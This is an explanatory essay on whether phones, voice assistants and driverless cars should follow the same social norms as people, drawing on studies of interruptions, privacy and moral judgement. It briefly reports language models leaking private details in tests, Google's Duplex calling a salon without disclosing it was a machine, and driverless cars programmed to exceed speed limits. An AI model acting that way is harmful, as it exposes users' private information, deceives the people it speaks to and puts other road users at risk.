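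Suppose the phone recognises the number of her child's school and assigns a probability of 1 to the call being urgent. Telling her now is then worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. Ringing has a net value of 11.5 and vibrating 13.2, but the phone can do better by vibrating first and ringing only if she doesn't react. That is worth 18 − 1.2 − 0.2 × 6.5 = 15.5, if we ignore the few seconds' delay.

But adding up annoyance doesn't capture the whole norm. If only one other reader were in the room, a ring would add only 0.2 points of annoyance, and the phone would ring under this rule. Most people would still expect it to be silent, because the norm applies in a library however many people are there. A designer could add a fixed penalty for breaking the norm, like the one Malle and colleagues proposed, to the total annoyance.

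It is also unclear who would choose the weight for bystanders, since only the owner can change the phone's settings.

### How could a phone tell that it is in a library?

Malkin, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Multimodal Estimation of User Interruptibility for Smart Mobile Telephones* that a phone should ideally consider the caller's relationship to the owner, as well as where the owner is and what she is doing. An address book gives some information about the relationship. The phone has several sources of evidence about the owner's location and activity, but none is reliable alone.

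| Evidence | What might suggest a library | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite location | The phone is at the library's address | The signal is weak indoors, and the building may have a café |
| Wi-Fi | The library's network is in range | The network also reaches the pavement outside |
| Calendar | An entry such as "study, main library" | People don't schedule most of their visits |
| Microphone | The room is quiet | So is an empty flat, and a pocket muffles everything |
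| Motion sensor | The owner is sitting still | She also sits still on her sofa |
| Camera | Shelves, desks and people reading | It sees nothing from inside a bag, and it films bystanders |

The phone doesn't need to be certain where it is, because the rule already allows for uncertainty. If the only alternative to the library is a place where nobody else can hear, then by the numbers above the phone should vibrate once the chance that it is in the library reaches about 15%. But a missed call may matter more than in this example, and a phone that vibrated whenever there was a slight chance it was in a library would be hard to hear at home.

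*SenSay* (Siewiorek, Smailagic and colleagues, 2003), from Carnegie Mellon University, was an early attempt to do this with real sensors. The user wore microphones, light sensors and motion sensors on the body, with a sensor box at the waist, and a notebook computer controlled the phone. The software put the user into one of four states, using up to ten minutes of recent data so that the phone wouldn't keep switching between them.

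| State | Evidence | What the phone did |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterruptible | A conversation, or an important event in the calendar | Ringer off, vibration only in low light, callers got a text message |
| Active | A lot of movement or noise | Loud ringer and vibration |
| Idle | Little movement and little noise | Reminded the user of missed calls and suggested calls to make |
| Normal | Anything else | The phone's default settings |

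A person reading in a library is still and quiet. Unless she had put the visit in her calendar, the SenSay phone would have classed her as idle and offered her something to do. Its sensors would have worked correctly, but its designers took stillness and quiet as signs that a person was free, when in a library they suggest she is busy. Siewiorek and colleagues used data from eleven people to find thresholds for telling sitting from walking and running, but didn't report whether the phone interrupted anyone less.

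SenSay also let a caller get through in an emergency by calling again within three minutes. This relies on the custom that people usually call straight back only when they have a good reason. The iPhone has long had a similar option with the same three-minute limit.

### What phones and speakers do now

Phones now have much better sensors than SenSay, but they still leave most of the decision to their owners. Apple's Focus modes, introduced in 2021, let an owner choose which people and apps may interrupt her, and can switch on at a set time or place. Google's Pixel phones can go silent at a location or on a Wi-Fi network the owner has chosen. A person who visits the same library every week can therefore solve DARPA's problem in a minute or two, if she thinks of it. Apple also offers an option to switch a Focus on automatically, based on signals such as location and app use. In 2024 it added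 a mode that uses an AI model to select which notifications are important enough to show.

Since 2018, Pixel phones have been able to screen calls with a synthetic voice that asks who is calling and why. The owner reads the answer on the screen and can tap a reply, so she can handle a call silently in a library. Apple added a similar feature for unknown numbers in 2025. Calls from numbers in the owner's contacts, such as her child's school, normally still ring.

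Voice assistants can also lower their voices. In 2018 Amazon gave Alexa a mode that makes it whisper back to a person who whispers. This works well beside a sleeping baby because the person has already decided to be quiet, and Alexa only has to copy her. The mode doesn't help when the assistant speaks unasked, because it has no whisper to copy.

The newest assistants speak more often without being asked. Amazon's Alexa+, which launched in 2025, can suggest leaving early because traffic is heavy, and the Echo speakers announced that autumn have sensors that let the assistant react when somebody enters the room. Google began replacing its older home assistant with Gemini in late 2025, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that a more personal Siri would be based on Gemini models. These models are far better at understanding what people say, but that alone doesn't enable them to judge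 when to keep quiet.

DARPA's 2017 complaint about AI phone-answering systems is now about half right. Phones can silence a ring or speak quietly, and an AI system can answer the call without disturbing anyone. But these features mostly work only if the owner has switched them on, chosen the place or whispered first. A phone with factory settings will still usually ring in an unfamiliar library. Even if it recognised the library, it might not apply the norm, since the models in NormAct often failed to apply unstated norms.

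### Can an assistant tell when to step in?

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, tested this with ProVoice-Bench, a set of 1,182 synthetic recordings. In each one, a model hears people talking, sees information from the user's phone, such as appointments, and decides whether to speak. It may have to offer help someone seems to need, correct a statement that contradicts the phone's information, or listen for a topic or sound the user has specified. In many recordings, it should say nothing.

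The researchers tested four models with openly available weights. They also ran three of them in a mode where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Spoke when it should have | Spoke when it shouldn't have | False alarms in the sound task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimo-Audio | 49.1% | 25.5% | 10.7% |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 74.0% | 28.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.7% | 38.2% | 40.0% |
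| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 74.2% | 16.9% | 68.0% |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 94.1% | 86.6% | 36.0% |
| Step-Audio-R1, reasoning | 87.6% | 29.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.8% | 37.7% | 40.0% |

Without reasoning, Step-Audio-R1 spoke up nearly every time, whether or not it was needed. Reasoning made it much more selective. In the sound task, however, reasoning gave all three models more false alarms. Xu and colleagues don't explain this result, which is discouraging if a phone has to judge from sound what is happening in a room.

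These error rates would be a bigger problem in daily life, where an assistant seldom has a good reason to interrupt. Suppose an assistant should speak at 50 of every 1,000 moments when it could. With the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, it would speak correctly about 37 times and needlessly about 161 times, so about four out of five interruptions would be unwanted. The best closed models might do better, but Xu and colleagues didn't test any.

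The benchmark also doesn't penalize bad manners. A model scores well if it interrupts a user to correct him about his own diary, even while he is talking to his boss. Ghanadan told C4ISRNET in 2017 that norms involving culture and hierarchy needed more research. A machine would need such norms in a situation like this.

*RESPOND* (Lee, Andrist and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves part of this judgement to the designer. The system predicts, almost word by word, whether a listener should stay silent, murmur something like "mm-hmm" or start to speak. One setting controls how often it murmurs and another how readily it starts to speak, so a designer can make it lively for brainstorming and reserved for counselling. The researchers trained it on more than 850 hours of recorded video calls and calculated what share of the time each person spent murmuring and speaking. A high setting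 therefore makes the system behave like the people who murmured most or spoke most.

In those recordings, listeners were silent in about 94% of the five-second windows. The researchers then discarded most of the silent windows so that all three kinds of behaviour were equally common. This helps a model learn the rare kinds, but it could also teach the model to speak too readily unless the dials correct for it. The dials also don't detect the setting, so somebody has to tell the system whether it is in a brainstorming session or a counselling room.

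An assistant could instead learn from its user's reactions. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained one on simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 invented people, who differed in when they wanted to hear from it, how much it should do without asking and how it should talk. The assistant then adapted to each real user on the device itself. In a 34-person study, participants preferred its responses more often and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. But only the user gives feedback, so if she likes hearing the football scores on the bus, the assistant will learn to announce them there even if other passengers object.

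### Raising a hand before speaking

Group conversation is harder for an assistant because speaking takes up everyone's time. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that joins a meeting about a document it has read, and speaks only when people get a fact wrong or can't find one that is in the document.

People generally prefer to correct their own mistakes, so Jarvis gives them a chance to do it.

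1. After each remark, a language model checks whether the group has misstated or is missing something that the document settles.
2. A separate check looks for signs that somebody has already put it right.
3. If the problem comes up in two checks and nobody has fixed it, Jarvis prepares an answer based on specific sentences in the document.
4. It waits for two seconds of silence before speaking, and stops if somebody talks over it for half a second.

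The researchers tested this on artificial conversations about 180 research papers, with 4,320 planted events. When the speakers resolved a problem themselves, Jarvis stayed silent 97% of the time. It responded to 91% of the questions that nobody had answered and 77% of the uncorrected errors. The researchers then removed both the delay and the check for corrections, and replayed the cases in which a speaker made a mistake and corrected it. Jarvis stayed silent in only 16% of these cases, and in 80% it spoke before the speaker could finish the correction. Its restraint seems to come largely from waiting and checking for a correction, which is encouraging because such a rule is easy to program.

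In live Zoom meetings with 23 participants, Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times. Of these, 148 agreed with the paper under discussion, 15 were partly right, and one, which Jarvis never delivered, was wrong. Jarvis acted on only 52 of the 84 errors the researchers had planted, so people shouldn't take its silence as a sign that they are right.

In part of each meeting, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and waited for permission instead of speaking. Participants rated this as less intrusive, with the score for not being intrusive rising from 3.57 to 4.70 out of 5. But everyone experienced the hand-raising second, so they may have been getting used to Jarvis. Ten participants preferred hand-raising, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depended. Oh and colleagues describe this as a preference for hand-raising, although fewer than half of the participants chose it.

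An assistant that raises a hand, like a phone that vibrates in a library, signals that there is something to hear and lets people choose when to hear it. But permission took more than 6.5 seconds in half of cases, and more than 50 seconds in the slowest tenth. Sometimes a participant supplied the same fact before Jarvis got permission, and Jarvis repeated it anyway.

Even accurate corrections were sometimes unwelcome. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly about the paper. Nine said they wouldn't want Jarvis in formal or high-stakes settings such as interviews, and six wouldn't want it in private conversations with family and friends. People in ordinary meetings may be less tolerant of Jarvis than the participants were, because 11 of the 23 had a background in computing or engineering and one of the researchers led every meeting.

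### Talking to a machine in public

The user's own voice can also disturb people. Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechLess*, asked eight people to wear Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses for a week, at least six hours a day. Participants avoided talking to the glasses in libraries, lectures and offices, even when they wanted help. (The paper gives the count for this complaint as nine, more than the eight participants, so it may refer to comments.) One participant had wanted to look something up in class but couldn't without disturbing everyone. The glasses have a light that is meant to reassure bystanders by showing when the device is listening, but it made some wearers feel stared at.

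The researchers then built an assistant that lets users say less. It stores earlier requests along with the place, the time and what the user was looking at. A person who often asks when the next M11 bus arrives can stand at the same stop and just say "bus?", or press a button without speaking.

In a laboratory test with 18 people, the assistant answered correctly 95.4% of the time when they asked full questions, 86.7% when they used a few words and 83.3% when they said nothing. The short requests used about half as many words as the full questions, and people rated their mental effort at 25 instead of 48 on a scale of 0 to 100.

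Another 13 people used a phone version for a week. They rated the difficulty of speaking aloud in public at 4.28 out of 7 with full questions and 2.63 with the shorter or silent ones. Of their 57 diary entries, 36 favoured the shorter or silent questions for public or routine use. Because the researchers had asked them to speak aloud in various places and suggested a daily number of requests, the study shows how people felt about talking to a phone in public but not how often they would choose to do it.

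People evidently follow the library's norm of quiet even when they talk to machines, and go without the machine's help to do so. Assistants are not held back in the same way. Kim and colleagues reduced what bystanders hear by having the machine store more information, including a description of each scene the user was looking at. Bystanders might therefore hear less but be described in someone else's stored memories.

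### What may an assistant say in front of guests?

Suppose a woman is having dinner with friends when her kitchen speaker reads out a message from her clinic, saying that her test results are back and the doctor wants to see her on Thursday. The speaker did something badly wrong by revealing her medical information to her friends, even though nobody was talking and the volume was fine.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains why with her theory of *contextual integrity*, set out in a 2004 article and later in the book *Privacy in Context*. In her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that they keep it secret or control all of it. A patient tells her doctor things she wouldn't tell her employer, and the doctor may pass them to a specialist but not to a neighbour.

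Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features. A change in any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

| Feature | The clinic's message | When the speaker reads it aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The speaker, on the clinic's behalf |
| Recipient | The patient | The patient and her guests |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Health | Health |
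| Terms on which it flows | In confidence | To anyone within earshot |

The words of the message haven't changed, so a filter that looked only for forbidden content would have to ban all health messages, even those she wants to hear when she is alone and has her hands in the sink. An assistant that followed Nissenbaum's theory would consider who was listening. It could read out a message from another guest who is running late, but not one from the same guest about a surprise party for the hostess.

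Smart speakers are poorly equipped to do this. Amazon's and Google's can learn the voices of people in a household and withhold personal information when somebody else asks for it. But voice recognition only identifies the person asking, and it is hard to detect a silent guest by sound. A kitchen camera that identified everyone at the table could detect the guest, but it would create a new privacy problem.

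It is usually easier to change how a device delivers a message. An iPhone with face recognition can hide the text of a message on its lock screen until its owner looks at it, and earphones can read a message to one person. A speaker can't direct its voice to one person in a room, but it could say "You have a message" and send the text to its owner's phone. Even the sender's name can reveal too much if the sender is a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer. When the speaker can't tell who is present, leaving out the name delays its owner by a few seconds, while reading the message aloud might do her much more harm.

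Nissenbaum's theory is weaker where customs haven't formed yet. People have had only about a decade to work out what a kitchen speaker may repeat, compared with centuries for doctors. Nissenbaum allows norms to change, and her test is whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting, such as getting patients to speak frankly to their doctors. Designers can reason from those purposes, although two reasonable families might still want different things from the same speaker.

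### When a speaker listens by mistake

A speaker can also send information from the kitchen to a company. It listens continuously for its wake word, using a small program that compares incoming sound with a learned pattern. Requiring a close match makes the speaker ignore people who mumble, but allowing a loose one makes it start recording when nobody has called it.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television shows twice to popular smart speakers in the United States and Britain. Counting only dialogue without the wake word, they observed up to 0.95 mistaken activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of these lasted at least ten seconds. At the highest rate, a household with four hours of talk or television a day would trigger its speaker about four times daily. Television has more continuous dialogue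 than most kitchens, so this estimate is probably high, and manufacturers may have improved their software since.

Recordings that people listened to suggest these mistakes were common. In July 2019, the Belgian broadcaster VRT listened to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings that a contractor had been reviewing and judged that 153 of them should never have been made. The same month, The Guardian reported that contractors reviewing Siri recordings regularly heard confidential medical information.

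The best-known case happened in Portland, Oregon, in 2018, when an Echo recorded a couple's conversation at home and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the speaker mistook a word for "Alexa" and later parts of the conversation for a request to send a message. It asked aloud whom to send it to, took something the couple said for a name, asked them to confirm it, and heard "right". The speaker had politely asked permission, but the couple apparently didn't notice, so designers who rely on spoken confirmation risk the same failure.

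In terms of contextual integrity, a conversation between two people at home gained a recipient that neither had chosen. Plaintiffs in the United States made a similar complaint in court. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded people without being called, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over its assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

Apple's settlement offered people who had owned or bought a device up to $20 for each one. A dinner guest recorded by the host's device had the same complaint as the host but couldn't claim any money, because the guest had no device to claim for.

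Mistaken activations may matter more with the newest assistants, because they can do more once activated. In March 2025, Amazon also withdrew a setting that let owners of some Echo speakers keep their recordings on the device, and it now processes requests in the cloud. Recordings from mistaken activations on those speakers will therefore leave the house, though the change doesn't affect how often such activations happen.

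### Do language models respect these norms?

Researchers have turned Nissenbaum's theory into tests for the kind of model that now runs these assistants. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in situations where people would not. In *PrivacyLens*, Shao and colleagues (2024) had models carry out tasks such as writing a message on a user's behalf. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when the researchers only asked them whether sharing the information was acceptable. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap in their hidden-present experiment, where models were better at choosing an action than at writing a plan.

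Those models are now old. *CIMemories* (2025) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, on a problem closer to a household assistant's. Such an assistant accumulates facts about its owner and has to decide which ones each task needs. The researchers invented users with more than 100 personal details each. A medical diagnosis, for example, might be essential in a letter to an insurer but out of place in one to a landlord.

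GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the details inappropriately after one task, but 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1%, because the model leaked different details each time. Some other models had much higher rates, up to 69%, and models with lower rates often left out details that the task needed.

All three tests use written text. None tests a smart speaker in a kitchen with guests at the table, where the model would also have to work out who was there. The rise from 0.1% to 25.1% is still a serious problem for a device that people keep for years. Even a model that is nearly always right can read out the clinic's message in front of guests, and one such mistake is enough to disclose it.

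## Should machines follow the same norms as people?

Ghanadan said that assistants must obey "the same norms we do", but he didn't say whether he meant the same rules or rules that protect people equally well. The same rule can protect people less well when a machine follows it. A dinner guest who overhears a family quarrel pretends not to have noticed and has forgotten most of it by the next day. A kitchen speaker that also gives no sign of having heard may still send a recording to a company.

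Ghanadan also didn't say which people's norms machines should follow. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. People also have different duties. A learner driver in Britain has to display a red L, and an ambulance may pass a red light, but both belong to the same community of road users as everybody else. Malle and colleagues count an agent's role as part of the context, so "being a machine" could be another role in their scheme. Ghanadan's claim is easy to accept in this looser sense, but designers can no longer use it to decide which norms to build in.

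### Seven troubles with copying people

In 2023 two philosophers at Delft University of Technology objected that robotics researchers treat following a norm as the same thing as behaving well. They listed seven problems with robots that comply with norms.

| Trouble | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Norm biases | The people who choose the robot's norms mostly come from one group and overlook the norms of others. |
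| Paternalism | Experts decide which norms are good for users, and the robot presses users to follow them. |
| Tyranny of the majority | Users vote on the norms, and the robot disregards everyone on the losing side. |
| Pluralistic ignorance | People claim to support a norm that most of them privately dislike, and the robot adopts it. |
| Paths of least resistance | A community has rejected a norm in principle but still follows it from habit, and the robot learns the habit. |
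| Outdated norms | People drop a norm, and the robot goes on following it. |
| Norm change caused by robots | People adopt new norms to fit in with the robot and lose older ones that they valued. |

Solving one problem can create another. For example, letting users vote on a machine's norms avoids paternalism but allows the majority to override the minority. In Sarathy and colleagues' library example, the 42% of people who thought talking was permitted would have lost such a vote.

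Pluralistic ignorance could affect a driverless car on a freeway. Suppose most drivers would prefer to drive at 65 miles per hour, but each believes the others want to do 75 and keeps up with them. A car trained on recordings of these drivers learns to do 75. Other drivers then see one more vehicle doing 75, which seems to confirm that people want to go that fast. A survey might not reveal the mistake, because people who think they are alone in disliking a norm tend to keep quiet about it.

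Outdated norms are a more likely problem for assistants that make calls. People used to phone their friends without warning, but many now send a message first. An assistant that learned from older conversations would still call without warning. Updating it constantly isn't a complete solution, because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people breaking it. Twenty years ago, an office worker who dressed like Steve Jobs might have been scruffy or ahead of his time. A machine that copies him immediately may be adopting a habit that never spreads, but if it waits to find out, it will lag behind its community.

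The last problem would remain even if a machine had perfect manners. People who often use voice assistants can get into the habit of giving curt orders, because the assistants understand those best. In a 2019 survey by the British polling firm YouGov, more than half of smart-speaker owners admitted to being rude to their devices, though the survey can't establish whether they then became ruder to people. This problem differs from Jackson and Williams's worry about robots that seem willing to do wrong, because here the assistant does nothing wrong and people change their own behaviour to suit it.

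The Delft philosophers want researchers to keep working on norm-compliant robots. They recommend focus groups in which people say whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect it. They would include marginalised groups in the design and keep retraining robots on material that reflects current norms. They admit that technical fixes won't solve many of the problems.

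Supporters of norm-compliant robots have a good reply to several of these objections. Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, want robots to keep updating the norms they learn and to treat them as graded, so a rule that barely half of a community supports need not become an absolute ban. A machine also can't avoid the issue by having no norms, because a phone in a library either rings or stays silent. If its designers don't consult the library's users, it will follow the designers' own preferences, which is at least as paternalistic.

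But better learning doesn't help when the norm itself is bad. If people in an office pay more attention to male voices, a more accurate algorithm will be more likely to pick a male voice for an assistant that gives instructions. Somebody has to decide that the machine shouldn't follow that norm, and they can't base that decision only on data about what people do.

### Do people already hold machines to other standards?

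The best-known evidence that people apply different norms to machines comes from *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015). Its two online experiments gave a total of 316 people versions of a story about a runaway train in a mine. Four miners on board will die if the train hits a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner. People expected the robot, more strongly than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for failing to do so.

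Later work weakened the claim that people apply different norms to humans and robots. In Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, people again blamed the human more for switching the train and the robot more for doing nothing, but only when a drawing showed a mechanical-looking robot. The difference disappeared with a humanoid robot, and it could also disappear when the story dwelt on the victims' plight. An effect that depends on how the robot is drawn is a weak reason to give machines their own moral code.

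In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three studies using a dilemma about national security. They concluded that people apply the same norms to artificial and human agents but blame them to different degrees. Malle's group reached much the same conclusion in 2025 after thirteen studies. The remaining difference was that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to act. This may be because people sympathize with a person who can't bring herself to kill somebody, rather than because they believe robots have different duties.

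Other studies have had mixed results on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants judged an AI more harshly than a human in a trolley dilemma, whatever it did, but judged the two alike when saving people meant pushing a man off a footbridge. Researchers at the University of Turku in Finland found that people approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. But Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a machine. When people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, so a company might escape some blame if its machine looks autonomous enough.

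In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) repeated the mine story with 1,002 American adults and also asked about the people who build the robot. They divided participants into four groups, and each group judged a different agent.

| Who was judged | Switching is permissible | Agent should switch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
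| Engineers, for programming the robot to switch | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The results for the repairman and the robot were almost equal, and the 5.6-point gap in the last column was not statistically significant. Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice, most clearly when compared with the robot on its own (65.3% versus 78.7%). The gap between the engineers and the repairman was smaller and just missed significance, so the study is weaker evidence that people hold programmers to a stricter standard than a person at the scene.

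Chen and Xie suggest, as one explanation, that an engineer who programs the choice turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. This would apply to everyday norms too. A driver who rolls through an empty junction decides for one car on one occasion, but Tesla decided in advance for thousands of cars when it programmed the rolling-stop feature it later recalled. Some participants, however, objected to giving a machine such a decision at all. The study can't separate these reasons, and it didn't specify whether the engineers had written a rule or trained the robot on data.

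The results also pose a small problem for anyone who wants to write norms in logic. In the usual systems, an obligatory action must also be permitted, but 89 of the 1,002 participants said both that the agent should switch the train and that doing so was impermissible.

Stories about killing miners are little help in working out what manners people expect of machines, and not much more help with how people want driverless cars to behave in traffic. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies in which people wanted drivers and driverless cars to make similar choices in fatal accidents. But none of this research shows whether people want a driverless car to speed when everyone else does. In a 2018 public consultation, the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland asked whether a driverless car should ever exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement or edge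 forward through a crowd of pedestrians. Respondents disagreed, and consultations mainly attract people with a professional interest or a strong opinion, so they can't replace a representative survey.

### Norms that only machines would have

In 2018 Google demonstrated an assistant called Duplex that phoned a hair salon to book an appointment. It said "mm-hmm" in the right place, and the woman who answered gave no sign of knowing she was talking to a machine. Duplex followed the norms for people, who don't begin calls by announcing that they are human. Many people were nonetheless appalled, and Google promised that the system would identify itself as a machine.

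The duty to disclose that one is a machine has no human equivalent. It makes sense because people assume that a caller who sounds human can be embarrassed, will probably forget the details and can make only so many calls in a day, and none of this is true of Duplex.

A delivery robot should also give way more readily than a person, because it has no passenger in a hurry. A smart speaker shouldn't record by default, because it can keep every word indefinitely. Some laws already require parts of these norms.

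| Norm | Law | Main limit | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that you are an AI | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Doesn't apply where it is obvious | August 2026 |
| Disclose that you are an AI | California's bot law | Covers only online accounts that mislead people to influence a sale or a vote | July 2019 |
| Disclose that you are an AI | California's companion chatbot law | Leaves out ordinary smart speakers | January 2026 |
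| Give way to pedestrians | Florida's delivery robot law | Covers pavements and crossings | 2017 |
| Don't collect data by default | EU General Data Protection Regulation | Allows whatever data a service needs for its purpose | May 2018 |

Florida's law on delivery robots is close to a direct answer to this question. It gives a robot on the pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that the robot must yield to human pedestrians and must not unreasonably get in their way. The robot therefore follows the same norms as people, with extra duties where treating it equally would be unfair to them. A similar rule for lifts would settle who goes first in AJung Moon's example.

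The law on recording is the weakest of the three for bystanders. The European regulation makes companies limit what they collect by default, but it doesn't forbid a speaker to listen for its wake word or prevent other speech from triggering a recording by mistake. A California law of 2015 requires manufacturers of internet-connected televisions to tell people about voice recognition during set-up, so guests who visit later miss the notice.

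Disclosure is harder for driverless cars, which can't speak to other road users. In a British survey of about 4,800 people, 87% agreed that it must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself, but only 44% of a smaller group of experts surveyed by the same researchers agreed. Mercedes-Benz has had permission since 2023 to test turquoise lights for this purpose in California and Nevada. A driver who saw the light on the car ahead would know that it is unlikely to speed up if she flashes her headlights. Pedestrians would also know which cars will always stop for them, and if Millard-Ball is right, some would take advantage of this.

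### Whose norms count when communities differ?

Norms for machines may vary between countries as much as norms for people do. The largest study of the question is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in 2018. Players from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players nearly everywhere preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

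The sample is far from representative, because people chose to play and many were young men. Few cars will ever face such a choice. The finding about illegal crossing is the most useful for everyday driving, since it suggests that how much consideration a car should give a jaywalker depends on how seriously people take the rule against jaywalking.

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a more controlled study, found less variation. It compared people in the United States and Japan, who differed somewhat in the norms they imposed on robots but blamed robots in similar ways. If that holds more widely, a company might need to give its machines different rules in each country but could expect similar complaints when a machine broke them.

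Norms are harder to follow when they differ among people in the same place. The Delft philosophers imagine a receptionist robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, as the staff would expect, and so insults a Muslim visitor who wears a veil. Programming the robot with national customs wouldn't have prevented this, because both norms exist in the same city.

In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways of deciding what an AI system should do: collecting the public's opinions, training the system on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written set of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy.

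Machines can handle disagreements about everyday norms more easily than moral controversies, because they can often choose an option that nobody minds much. The receptionist robot can avoid mentioning the veil. A phone can stay quiet in a library where people disagree about talking, since those who would have tolerated a call lose little by not hearing one. Holding back works when it causes little inconvenience and doesn't offend anyone. It fails for a robot that has to greet a visitor, because the robot must either offer a hand or not, and someone may resent either choice.

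### One car, three standards

A driverless car might join a California freeway where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but traffic is moving at 75. It could follow the norms of the drivers around it, the law alone, or norms made for machines.

| Standard | What the car does | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same norms as people | Does 75 with everyone else | Blends in, and nobody has to pass it | Breaks the law as a matter of policy, and crashes are more violent |
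| The law only | Does 65 in the right-hand lane | Officials can check it, and passengers know what to expect | Holds people up, and merging is awkward |
| Norms made for machines | Does 65, stays out of the faster lanes, shows a light and leaves room for others to merge | Limits the nuisance to other drivers and warns them about it | Somebody has to write the norms, and drivers have to learn them |

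In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's driverless car project, told Reuters that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding vehicles were speeding, because going slower could be dangerous. This argument has some force when a car is merging, but a car at 75 mph has a third more energy to lose in a crash than one at 65, since energy rises with the square of speed. Google had also given itself this exception. California has long required companies to certify that their cars will obey the traffic code except where breaking it makes people safer, which is a much narrower exception than keeping up with traffic.

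The law-abiding car delays its passenger by only 74 seconds over ten miles. It affects other drivers more. If its lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour at 75 mph, each mile of the lane holds 20 vehicles, and those behind the car gain on it at 10 mph. About 31 of them will catch up with it over the ten miles, and each will have to change lanes or slow down.

That overstates the problem, because California already requires slower vehicles to keep to the right-hand lane, where they mix with lorries limited to 55 mph. A car doing 65 mph there will often be overtaking. The main difficulty comes when the car has to join traffic moving 10 mph faster or cross several lanes to reach an exit on the left.

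Norms made for machines could deal with those moments. A regulator might let driverless cars exceed the limit by 5 mph for the few seconds of a merge, provided they take longer routes to avoid left-hand exits in heavy traffic. The permission would be public and limited, and the regulator could withdraw it if crashes increased. But drivers would have to learn how the cars behave, and relearn it in each state if every state wrote its own version. So it seems best to start from the law and customs people already know, and to add a special rule only where the machine's different abilities or the absence of a driver give a reason for one.

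Some existing rules would suit driverless cars, though people largely ignore them. In California, a slow driver on a two-lane road where overtaking is unsafe must pull off at the next safe turnout if five or more vehicles are queuing behind. A driverless car could count the vehicles behind it and pull off whenever the rule applies.
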